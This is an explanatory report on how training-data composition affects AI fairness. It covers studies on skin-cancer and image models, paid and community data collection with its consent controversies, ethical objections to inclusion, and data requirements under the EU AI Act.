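For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so the labels did not depend on anyone judging a photograph. They matched 207 images of dark skin (types V and VI on the Fitzpatrick scale) with 208 of light skin (types I and II) as closely as possible by diagnosis, age, sex and date. All three systems they tested were worse at distinguishing cancers from harmless lesions on dark skin. One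 of them, ModelDerm, detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin.

They then fine-tuned two of the systems, which means that they continued the training of existing models on new data. They used 60% of the photographs, or about 390, and kept a fifth for testing. The AUCs before and after were:

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
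|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A few hundred varied images were enough to close the gap. But the training and test photographs came from the same clinics, and the team did not fine-tune a comparison model on light-skin images alone. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning the clinics' cameras and typical cases, particularly for HAM 10000, whose original training images were all taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. That would not easily explain why both models improved much more on dark skin. The test is also weak evidence of how the models would do at another hospital.

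### Filtering the web by language

The largest of these experiments varied the data while keeping the amount of training the same. Developers of models that match images to text commonly discard web images whose captions are not in English. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained one set of models on English image-text pairs only and another on pairs from around the world, with the other captions machine-translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three of each kind to check that the differences were not due to chance. These were the scores, in per cent:

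| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Finding the right caption for an image (COCO) | 59.3 | 54.0 |

Training on worldwide data instead of English-only data raised scores on all four geographically varied tests but lowered them on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries. A developer who looked only at those two popular benchmarks would conclude that English filtering improved the model. The English-only model also mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada.

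Training on worldwide data improved recognition more for poorer homes, but most of the income gap remained. On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of items in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points.

The trade-off with the Western benchmarks is partly avoidable. Models trained on worldwide data and then briefly on English data could match or beat the English-only models on those benchmarks while keeping an advantage on the varied ones. Models that started with English data stayed behind on the varied benchmarks even after fine-tuning on worldwide data. For skin images, by contrast, a small amount of late fine-tuning was enough.

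A model trained on captions in many languages has to learn the words as well as the things they describe. Pouget and colleagues also trained models on the worldwide captions in their original languages, and these scored 46.2% on landmarks, against 49.5% for models trained on the captions translated into English. Translation may help because it pools the few captions in each rare language, but the landmark test used English names, which also favours models trained on English text. Neither approach helped every community. The model trained on translated worldwide data did better than the English-only model on MaRVL pictures chosen by speakers of Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin, but only about as well on those chosen by Swahili and Tamil speakers.

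### When the mix makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict whether changing a subgroup's share of the training data would affect a model's performance on that subgroup. They trained models on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then fine-tuned each on 11 datasets of the same size, in which a subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The effects varied widely. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether they made up none or all of its fine-tuning data. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

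Contrary to the usual explanations, subgroups that were rare in the original training data or had poor initial results did not consistently benefit from a larger share of the data. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on the model's internal representations, the numbers into which it converts each example before making a prediction. If examples with the same correct label have similar representations in two subgroups, training on one subgroup also helps the other.

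In one experiment, a model classified red and green digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so the model represented red and green digits alike, and fine-tuning on only one colour hardly affected accuracy on the other. But the task does depend on which digit is shown, and when fine-tuning left out digits above or below five, accuracy on the missing digits dropped sharply.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much changing the mix can alter a subgroup's accuracy when only the model's final layer changes. They measured the separation between two subgroups with the total variation distance, which is 0 when the representations have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. If this distance is at most ε for examples with the same label, a subgroup's accuracy can change by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The limit is loose in practice.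 For example, the distance between high and low digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 percentage points. The better evidence is that separation correlated with sensitivity to the mix across their real datasets, including when they trained models from scratch.

They then applied the idea to two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by the type of X-ray or the angle of view raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Other work also suggests that imaging conditions matter. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 challenge in which the best algorithm's accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar skin images to 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of clinical practice.

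These results do not show that a model can do without data from a group. In the main experiments, the models were first trained on a random sample that included every subgroup, so they had seen older patients before fine-tuning. When Alloula and colleagues trained from scratch, the mix mattered up to ten times as much. This may partly explain why Larrazabal and colleagues, who retrained their whole network, found a clear effect of sex. The categories were also coarse, such as white and non-white, and a model can be insensitive to the balance between them but still fail a smaller group within one. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

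### Wrong labels and data from elsewhere

Given enough data, a model can average out random labeling mistakes. But if annotators repeatedly make the same mistake for one group, extra examples make the model more likely to copy it. The evaluation may not reveal the problem, because the test labels usually come from the same annotators.

This could easily happen with skin cancer, because many developers use labels from dermatologists who have seen only a photograph. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge their images and compared the majority view with biopsy results. Among common diseases, the dermatologists recognised 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin, though the second figure is based on only 16 cancers. Adding thousands of dark-skin photographs with labels of that quality could train a model to miss the same cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues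 cite an experiment in which a melanoma model trained on dermatologists' majority labels did significantly worse than one trained on biopsy results.

In the chest X-ray collections, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Weng and colleagues mention that the program was known to misread "no change from previous" as no disease, even if the previous X-ray had shown disease. When they chose each patient's image at random instead of preferring images labelled with a disease, the models scored considerably worse, which suggests that many images labelled as healthy were not.

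Adding data from another place can also make a model perform worse. Alloula and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on part of the available data did better in a particular setting than models trained on all of it. The allocation law leaves out this possibility, because its second term can only fall as the total amount of data grows. This can happen, for example, when disease is more common at one hospital than at another. A model can then learn to guess from the hospital's scanner whether a patient has the disease, a shortcut like the one in Sourget and colleagues' test with two scanners. That shortcut is useless for a patient whose hospital has a different scanner or different disease rates.

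### Reweighting what is already there

Collecting data is expensive, so developers often change how much the existing examples count instead. The simplest method is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by its group's target share divided by its share of the data. To make the hospital's smallest group count for a fifth of the training, each of its 20 records would count ten times. This can help if the model has been ignoring a pattern specific to the group. But the hospital still has only 20 patients in that group, and anything unusual about them also counts ten times. Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to minimise the loss of whichever group it does worst on.

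Rolf and colleagues compared importance weighting and minimising the worst group's loss with changing the mix of groups in the training data, and found in their experiments that a good mix worked better than reweighting a poor one. Reweighting helped most when a group's share of the data was very small, and the advantage shrank as the mix approached the best one. On the image datasets, minimising the worst group's loss was more effective than importance weighting. They tried only importance weighting on the other datasets, where it had little effect on predictions of income or online course completion and made predictions of book ratings worse. They also proved that, for almost any choice of weights, some other mix of data would give an estimate of the loss with the same average and less variance.

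Daneshjou and colleagues tried three methods of this general kind on DeepDerm, and none reduced the gap between light and dark skin. They took this as further evidence that the training data was the problem. However, they grouped images by source and by whether the lesion was cancerous, so they didn't directly test reweighting by skin tone. The training data also came mostly from white patients, so there may have been few images of dark skin to reweight.

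### Is representative data sufficient, or necessary?

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. They support this with an argument about reweighting, not an experiment. They also consider a wide range of undesirable behaviour, including dangerous answers, whereas the experiments above mostly concern differences in accuracy.

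There is good evidence that representative data is not enough to make a model equally accurate for different groups. Weng and colleagues found gaps between men and women that persisted when the training data was split evenly, and even when it came from one sex only. Chen and colleagues proved that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors on both only with more information or with extra bias or variance. Adding bias or variance would make the model worse for one group, which few hospitals would want. If "representative" means proportional, the hospital's smallest group still gets 20 records, which may be far too few.

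A model does not need training data in the population's proportions. Rolf and colleagues' formula recommends a different mix even for the best average accuracy, and some subgroups in Alloula and colleagues' experiments did equally well at any share. Shen and colleagues argue that developers can give more weight to minority views, but this works only if the data already contains enough of those views. The gains on dark skin and on pictures from outside the West came from adding examples that the original training data lacked, which reweighting could not have supplied.

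## Collecting more varied data, and the objections to it

A developer whose model fails a neglected group often needs new data. They can take it from the web, pay people for it, work with a community that collects its own, or generate it with another model. These methods cost from almost nothing to tens of dollars per example. They also differ in whether the people in the data know it is being collected and can refuse. Some critics argue that certain groups would be right to refuse.

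### From a quota to a finished dataset

Two papers describe photograph collections in enough detail to show how paid collection works. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes 61,940 pictures of everyday objects. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes FHIBE, a set of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people that Sony built for testing models.

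Ramaswamy and colleagues began with a quota of roughly equal numbers of pictures for 40 kinds of object in six world regions, or about 258 per combination. They preferred objects that look different from place to place, but finding those objects requires a geographically varied dataset, which is what they were trying to build. So they searched older collections for labels that a model recognised poorly in one region after training on the others. They dropped animals such as gnus, because a worker in Romania, for example, could not photograph them, and kept objects such as stoves, spices and front doors.

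The quota also depended on where the crowdwork company Appen had workers. Most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, so a dataset balanced across regions can still have very little data from most countries in them. Workers also sent in too few pictures of stoves until the instructions defined a stove as any cooking surface.

More than 4,500 people took pictures for GeoDE. Each image cost $1.08, including quality checks but not the researchers' time. For FHIBE, Sony required its three suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people who submitted pictures of themselves was 12 times that. Suppliers could not reward participants for recruiting others, because Sony did not want anyone to feel pressured or rushed through the consent form. Participants also had to pass a short English test to show that they could understand the form.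 This requirement must have excluded many people in the countries Sony most wanted to reach.

Everyone in a FHIBE picture, including any second person, had to sign a consent form. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so no annotator had to guess these from a face. Professional annotators supplied only what was visible in the image, such as the outline of a body.

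The team discarded most of the pictures Sony had bought after checking them. Of 28,703 pictures, they rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted the picture might not be the person in it. Some of these pictures were already on the web. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay was partly responsible for such submissions, since suppliers offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave cheats a reason to pose as them. After these removals, a manual search still found 14 of 400 randomly chosen participants online.

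FHIBE's participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures where possible. Withdrawal is harder to enforce once other people have copies. Xiang and colleagues mention that some face datasets were retracted by their creators but still circulate as parts of other datasets.

Sony paid its suppliers nearly $308,500, or $10.75 for each picture collected and about $30 for each one it kept. Fixed costs such as legal advice and quality control added around $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per picture kept, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project at various times. Smaller teams face the same pressures. For *The Grind for Good Data*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 machine-learning practitioners, who described repeatedly having to trade off cost against scale, consistency and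 validity.

### IBM and the Flickr photographs

Taking pictures from the web avoids nearly all of these costs. In January 2019, researchers at IBM, whose service had done badly in *Gender Shades*, released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for about 970,000 photographs. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) argued in *Diversity in Faces* that age, gender and skin colour do not capture all the ways faces differ. They recorded ten kinds of information about each face, including distances between facial features, symmetry, and estimated age and gender. They aimed to help other researchers measure how varied a collection is, and did not claim that the faces were a balanced sample.

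The photographs came from a set of about 100 million that Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, had released in 2014. Merler and colleagues chose this set because it was large and many of its pictures had Creative Commons licences, which allow free reuse. They acknowledged that Flickr's users were a skewed group.

IBM used Flickr photos in a face recognition project without asking the photographers or the people pictured. NBC News reported this in March 2019, and Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) describes the backlash from photographers who had never imagined such a use. One picture, according to CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, showed two parents eating ice cream with their toddlers. IBM answered that the project was research meant to make face recognition more accurate. Fortune's *Millions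 of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) notes that IBM also offered to remove pictures, but NBC found that getting one removed was difficult.

HealthBlawg's *IBM’s Facial Recognition Database* (2019) called the critical coverage of IBM hyperbole, because the company had used licensed photographs and had not "scraped" anything. This is a fair defence on copyright. But a Creative Commons licence records what the photographer allows, and Xiang and colleagues say people often mistakenly assume that it also covers the privacy of those in the picture.

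Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, found their photographs in the dataset. It contained at least 61 of Vance's pictures and 24 of Janecyk's, according to a 2022 order in *Vance v. Microsoft* by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington. Janecyk photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names. Even if IBM had asked every photographer for permission, it could not have reached many of the people whose faces it measured.

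Vance sued IBM in January 2020 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to inform people and get a written release before collecting their biometric data. *Class Action Accuses IBM of ‘Flagrant Violations’ of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* (2020) summarises the allegation that IBM had collected, stored and shared scans of more than a million people's faces. IBM argued that the law exempts photographs, but a judge was not persuaded and let most of the claims proceed, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports. Similar suits followed in July 2020 against Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst, which had allegedly obtained the dataset.

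Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement between the parties. It says Microsoft and Amazon won because too little of their conduct had taken place in Illinois and because their staff had not used the dataset to improve any product. Google also won at first, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports a settlement on undisclosed terms. The courts therefore never made a final ruling on whether IBM had needed the consent of the people in the photographs.

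At Microsoft, at least, the dataset does not seem to have improved fairness. The court found that two people there had downloaded it. One, a contractor comparing face-recognition products, rejected the pictures because they were low quality and did not look like passport photographs. The other, an intern studying how people judge similar faces, needed several pictures of each person and gave up after looking through the dataset for about half an hour. Microsoft then spent two years in court over the dataset. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability.

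### What paid collections have achieved

Paid collections are too small to replace web data. Pouget and colleagues trained each of their models on 10 billion images, and collecting that many at GeoDE's price would cost nearly $11 billion. Developers can still use paid data to test models or add it to a larger training set.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced 29,820 ImageNet pictures in a training set of 38,353 with the same number from GeoDE, then trained the final layer of an image model. Accuracy on other GeoDE pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. It rose by 24 percentage points for pictures from Africa and 20 for those from Europe, which reduced the gap between them from 7.2 points to 3.3. Since Europe gained almost as much, most of the improvement probably came from matching the style of the test pictures, which workers had taken under the same instructions as the GeoDE training pictures.

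A test on Dollar Street is more convincing because other people took its photographs. Average accuracy on 13 kinds of object rose from 60% to 69%. The model became much better at recognising light fixtures (from 36% to 63%) but worse at dustbins (from 76% to 68%). The results by object do not show whether accuracy rose more for poorer homes than for richer ones.

Meta has concentrated on testing. In 2021 it released Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid people in the United States who had stated their own age and gender. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) used it to test the five winning systems from a deepfake detection competition, and found that the systems failed mostly on people with darker skin. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes a second version, with 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid people. Meta (2023) presents this version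 mainly as a way to test models after training. Meta did not publish what either version cost.

Xiang and colleagues compared the geographic make-up of several datasets, including COCO, a widely used set of web photographs. They also calculated Vendi Scores for the images. The regional figures are percentages of images, except for Casual Conversations v2, where they are percentages of videos.

| | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE | COCO |
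|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.0 | 44.7 | 3.0 |
| Asia and Oceania | 49.8 | 40.6 | 11.4 |
| Europe | 0.0 | 4.4 | 34.2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 42.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| North America | 7.7 | 6.0 | 48.3 |
| Vendi Score | 41.9 | 69.6 | 86.2 |

COCO has the highest Vendi Score even though more than 80% of its pictures come from Europe and North America. People in pictures taken for a paid task tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera, while people in web pictures appear in many positions. Paying people in many countries for pictures therefore adds some kinds of variety but loses others. Models did better on FHIBE than on web pictures in many tasks, so a good score on FHIBE may overstate how well a model performs.

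FHIBE's detailed labels help developers find out why a model fails. Three face-verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to greater variation in hairstyles. They also found that models detected people with darker skin more accurately in FHIBE, though the result was the opposite on an older web-based test. For one model, the difference in FHIBE disappeared among pictures that showed most of the body. A developer who saw only the overall gap might have collected pictures by skin tone and missed the problem.

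### Face scans in Atlanta

Paying people and giving them a form to sign does not guarantee consent. In October 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported that Google had used workers from the staffing agency Randstad to collect face scans in several US cities, particularly from people with darker skin. The scans were meant to improve face recognition on the forthcoming Pixel 4 phone, according to 11Alive's *Atlanta demands Google explain 'profoundly alarming' report*. Participants received a $5 gift card.

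Former workers said they were told to approach homeless people in Atlanta because homeless people were the least likely to talk to the media. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) reports further allegations that workers called the scan a "selfie game" or a survey and pressed people to sign the consent form without reading it.

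Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a report that Google managers directed the workers. DiversityInc's *Google May Have Targeted Black Homeless People in Facial Recognition Research* reports that the instructions came from Randstad, and that no Google manager was present when workers heard the order about homeless people. Most of the story comes from anonymous former workers, but Google investigated and concluded that the programme had violated company policy. 11Alive's *Google making changes to controversial program* reports that Google said it would change how it collected such data.

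Kahn (2019), in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*, points out the irony that companies run into ethical trouble even when they collect data to correct a bias. A quota can contribute to this. If a contractor has to deliver a set number of dark-skinned faces and nobody checks how it gets them, the cheapest way is to find people who need $5 and will not complain. To guard against this kind of pressure, Sony banned recruitment rewards and reviewed how suppliers described the project.

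### Communities that collect their own data

In a community project, people contribute because they want technology that works for them, often in their own language. The best-known example is Common Voice, which Mozilla started in 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud, other volunteers check the recordings, and anyone can use them. Ardila and colleagues (2020) reported that more than 50,000 people had contributed about 2,500 hours of speech by late 2019. The collection now covers well over 100 languages.

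Ardila and colleagues also trained speech recognisers for 12 languages. Starting from an English model reduced the share of wrong characters by an average of about 6 percentage points. But they were comparing training methods, so the result does not measure how much the recordings helped. Volunteers also select themselves. In English, for example, men have contributed far more recordings than women, so projects that let anyone contribute still need quotas.

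Masakhane is a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, many of which they speak. Its members have translated texts, labelled data and evaluated models. Adelani and colleagues created a collection of translated news in 16 African languages for *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), and found that the most effective way to adapt a large existing model to a new language or to news was to fine-tune it on a small amount of high-quality translation. Fine-tuning on a small number of skin images had a similarly large effect.

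Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, also wanted to keep control of the recordings people gave it. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people read sentences aloud in Māori. In ten days, roughly 2,500 people recorded about 310 hours, according to a 2022 article by Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review*. Te Hiku Media trained its own speech recogniser on the recordings. Unlike Mozilla with Common Voice, it does not publish them for anyone to use. Its licence treats the organisation as a guardian of the data and requires that any use benefit Māori people.

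Community projects can be cheap because people volunteer their time, and they can attract speakers whom a commercial supplier would struggle to find. But they depend on people having a reason to take part. For example, speakers of a threatened language may well want a speech recogniser, but few people would volunteer their faces for a police database.

### Generating the missing examples

A developer can also use a generative model to produce missing examples, such as chest X-rays of older women with a collapsed lung. These synthetic examples cost little, and a developer can produce enough to fill the quota for every subgroup.

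Moroianu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*, generated about 565,000 chest X-rays with a balanced mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups. They trained diagnostic models on these images, fine-tuned the models on real X-rays, and tested them on patients from five institutions. The gap in missed diagnoses between groups shrank by about 19%. Mixing real and synthetic images improved accuracy less. The order of training also mattered when Pouget and colleagues combined worldwide and English-only data.

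Synthetic data has the same basic limit as reweighting. A generator trained on only 20 patients from a group can add real information only if it learned about similar patients from other data. A generator can also misrepresent a group in ways that a developer will not notice by looking at the images, and a model trained on those images may learn the same errors. The test data therefore has to be real. Xiang and colleagues similarly criticize image benchmarks that rely on synthetic pictures, which they think miss the nuances of real settings.

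Synthetic faces belong to nobody, but the generators that produce them are trained on photographs of real people, often collected from the web. Using synthetic faces still raises the question of whether the people in those photographs gave permission.

### Does inclusion help the people included?

The activist and programmer Nabil Hassein objected to making face recognition work equally well on Black faces. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), he argued that the police already watch Black Americans more than others, and that a more accurate system would help them do so. He wanted people to oppose the technology instead of improving it.

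The usual reply is that an inaccurate system is dangerous too. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a picture of a thief. But this danger supports collecting better data only if the police will use the system anyway. If campaigners have a realistic chance of stopping it, better accuracy could weaken their case by removing one of their strongest complaints. More accurate matching also doesn't protect people whom the police correctly identify at a lawful protest.

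Hassein's objection is therefore strongest against training data for systems that search for a face among many people. It is weaker against test data, which can expose a system's failures without improving it, and which opponents of the technology can use as evidence. It is also weaker when people use face recognition for their own benefit, such as to unlock a phone, though a company could reuse the same scans for something else.

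The objection mostly fails in medicine, because patients with dark skin are harmed when a system such as ModelDerm misses more cancers on dark skin. Speech recognition is a mixed case, since a recogniser that works in a minority language lets its speakers dictate messages and caption videos but also lets a government search recorded phone calls in that language. Whether inclusion helps those speakers depends on who controls the system.

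### Asking more of people who have less

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar of information ethics, makes a broader objection in *Terms of Inclusion* (2020). She argues that talk of inclusion can leave power with the institutions that built a harmful system, which still decide who enters it and on what terms. The people the system has failed must hand over more data, and the institutions get credit for inviting them, a description that closely fits the Atlanta scans.

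Good pay and real consent address only part of the objection, because participants in FHIBE could withdraw their pictures but could not decide which models Sony would test or what anyone would do about the results. High pay can also pressure people who need the money, and 71.5% of FHIBE's pictures came from lower-middle-income countries.

Developers can reduce the burden by finding out what causes a failure before they ask anyone for data. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more pictures of marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility". For face verification, they suggest making the model work across different hairstyles instead. In medicine, Daneshjou and colleagues used pictures that clinics had already taken during treatment. This requires little of patients, but they may still get nothing in return if their own clinic can't afford the finished product.

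### Who decides for a community

Individual consent does not settle every question about data that belongs to a group. A recording of a traditional story may reveal something that a whole community considers its own, even if the storyteller agreed to the recording. An international network of Indigenous data experts published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to address this problem. The network wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which guide scientists in making data easy to find and reuse but do not cover who benefits.

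Te Hiku Media's licence is an example of such control, but its restrictions keep out well-meaning researchers as well as companies. Developers of large speech models may also leave the language out or train on whatever they find online. Common Voice does not restrict who can use its data, so its contributors cannot stop anyone from building a product they dislike.

Community control works best when the community has an institution that its members accept and that can make decisions for them, as many Indigenous peoples do. It therefore suits language data and medical or genetic research with a particular people. It is much harder to apply to subgroups such as women over 60 or people with darker skin, who have no common body to negotiate for them. Face datasets usually group people by traits like these, so each person decides individually whether to take part.

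### The privacy cost of recording traits

Disaggregated evaluation depends on labels for people's traits, but a record of someone's ancestry, disability or pronouns can harm that person if it leaks, and laws restrict who may collect such details. Combining traits increases the risk because it creates small groups whose members are easy to single out. FHIBE's participants fall into 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine pictures per combination and in some cases only one. Error rates for such small groups are also unreliable.

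Dataset creators can limit the personal information they publish. For FHIBE, Sony asked people about disability and pregnancy to check the mix of participants, but released only totals. It replaced bystanders in the background with generated scenery instead of blurring their faces, because a tattoo or birthmark can identify someone whose face is hidden. These measures cannot make FHIBE anonymous, because its purpose is to show identifiable people, and it relies on their consent to do so.

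Removing names from text may not be enough to make it anonymous. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed several years of conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It did not publish the conversations, because a combination of life events can identify someone and because participants had agreed to research but not to publication. It did release topic labels for each conversation, along with the user's age, gender and country. Other researchers can use these labels to compare groups, but cannot train a language model on the conversations or check the labels against the original text.

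Medical records offer a better compromise because a hospital often already has the relevant traits and can calculate error rates without sharing the records. Voices and faces are harder to protect because the recording itself can identify the person. In face recognition, collecting traits from a small group of consenting people whose pictures are used only for testing is much easier to defend than labeling every face in a training set with those traits.

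## Laws and guidelines that ask for representative data

Privacy law limits who may record people's traits, but some newer rules also call for developers to check how their systems treat different groups. The broadest is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for the data itself. It does not apply yet, and the technical standards meant to explain "representative" are unfinished. Medicine has more detailed guidance, most of it voluntary. Since January 2025, the US federal government has dropped many of its policies on bias and diversity in AI.

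### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, school admissions or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that is already covered by a safety law listed in Annex I. The provider, normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must comply with the article.

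The requirements apply to training data, validation data (which developers use to adjust a model and choose between versions) and test data. If a system does not learn from data, they apply only to its test data. Article 53 of the same Act and California's AB 2013 require certain developers to describe their training data but set no standard for its quality.

Paragraph 2 requires the provider's data management to cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measures. For example, a hiring tool trained on past interview invitations assumes that recruiters invited the most suitable people. The provider must also assess whether it has enough suitable data, identify any gaps that prevent it from complying, and work out how to address them.

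The same paragraph requires the provider to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce any it finds. The clause does not cover differences between subgroups that have none of these effects. It applies especially to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For instance, if a system sends more police to one district, they will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the system's prediction.

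The main test, in paragraph 3, is that data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible in view of the system's intended purpose. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, lacked these qualifications and would have required data to be free of errors. The summary above the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 10* still omits them, but it is not legally binding.

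This paragraph requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so the data need not match the general population. A provider can combine several datasets to meet this requirement. But the law sets no number for "sufficiently". In the earlier hospital example, a proportional sample of 1,000 records included 20 from the smallest group. The wording gives some support both to a provider who calls that sample representative and to a regulator who replies that 20 records are too few to have appropriate statistical properties for that group.

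Paragraph 4 adds that data must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A chest X-ray model might therefore need images from the kinds of scanner its customers own.

The Act's introductory recitals help courts interpret these clauses. Recital 67, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies the same quality test to labels. Dermatologists judging photographs for skin cancer missed more cancers on dark skin, so a dataset with plenty of dark-skin photographs could still fail the test if its labels were as inaccurate as those judgments.

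### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a provider can compare error rates for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but it needs a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups.

The original Act gave that ground only to providers of high-risk systems, in paragraph 5 of Article 10. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, deleted the paragraph and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, on these conditions:

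- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see it, under confidentiality obligations, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives it or has access to it.
- The provider deletes it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
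- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions and may use the permission only to look for the serious kinds of bias described in Article 10, though they are not obliged to look. The European Union gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits and can unfairly keep some groups from getting public services.

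The Commission's original proposal included the wider permission, according to a summary from IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange. In a joint opinion in January 2026, described by the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such use only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text applies the "strictly necessary" test to everyone.

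The conditions protect people from having their ethnicity or health records shared, but they make testing harder. A provider that has deleted its labels after one correction may need to collect them again to check the next version of its model. The ban on access by other parties could also prevent outside researchers from repeating the test.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 10 is not yet binding. It was due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to the Annex I products a year later, but the amendment postponed both dates because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

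| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since July 2026 | Permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias (Article 4a) |
| From 2 December 2027 | Article 10, for Annex III uses such as hiring |
| From 2 August 2028 | Article 10, for AI in Annex I products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2030 | Compliance by providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems |

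The permission came first so that providers could start looking for bias before they have to. Existing privacy and discrimination laws still apply.

Many older systems may never have to comply. If a provider sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including ones that might reduce bias. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change significantly.

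The Commission can also limit Article 10 for Annex I products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery has already moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission must add similar requirements to the machinery law.

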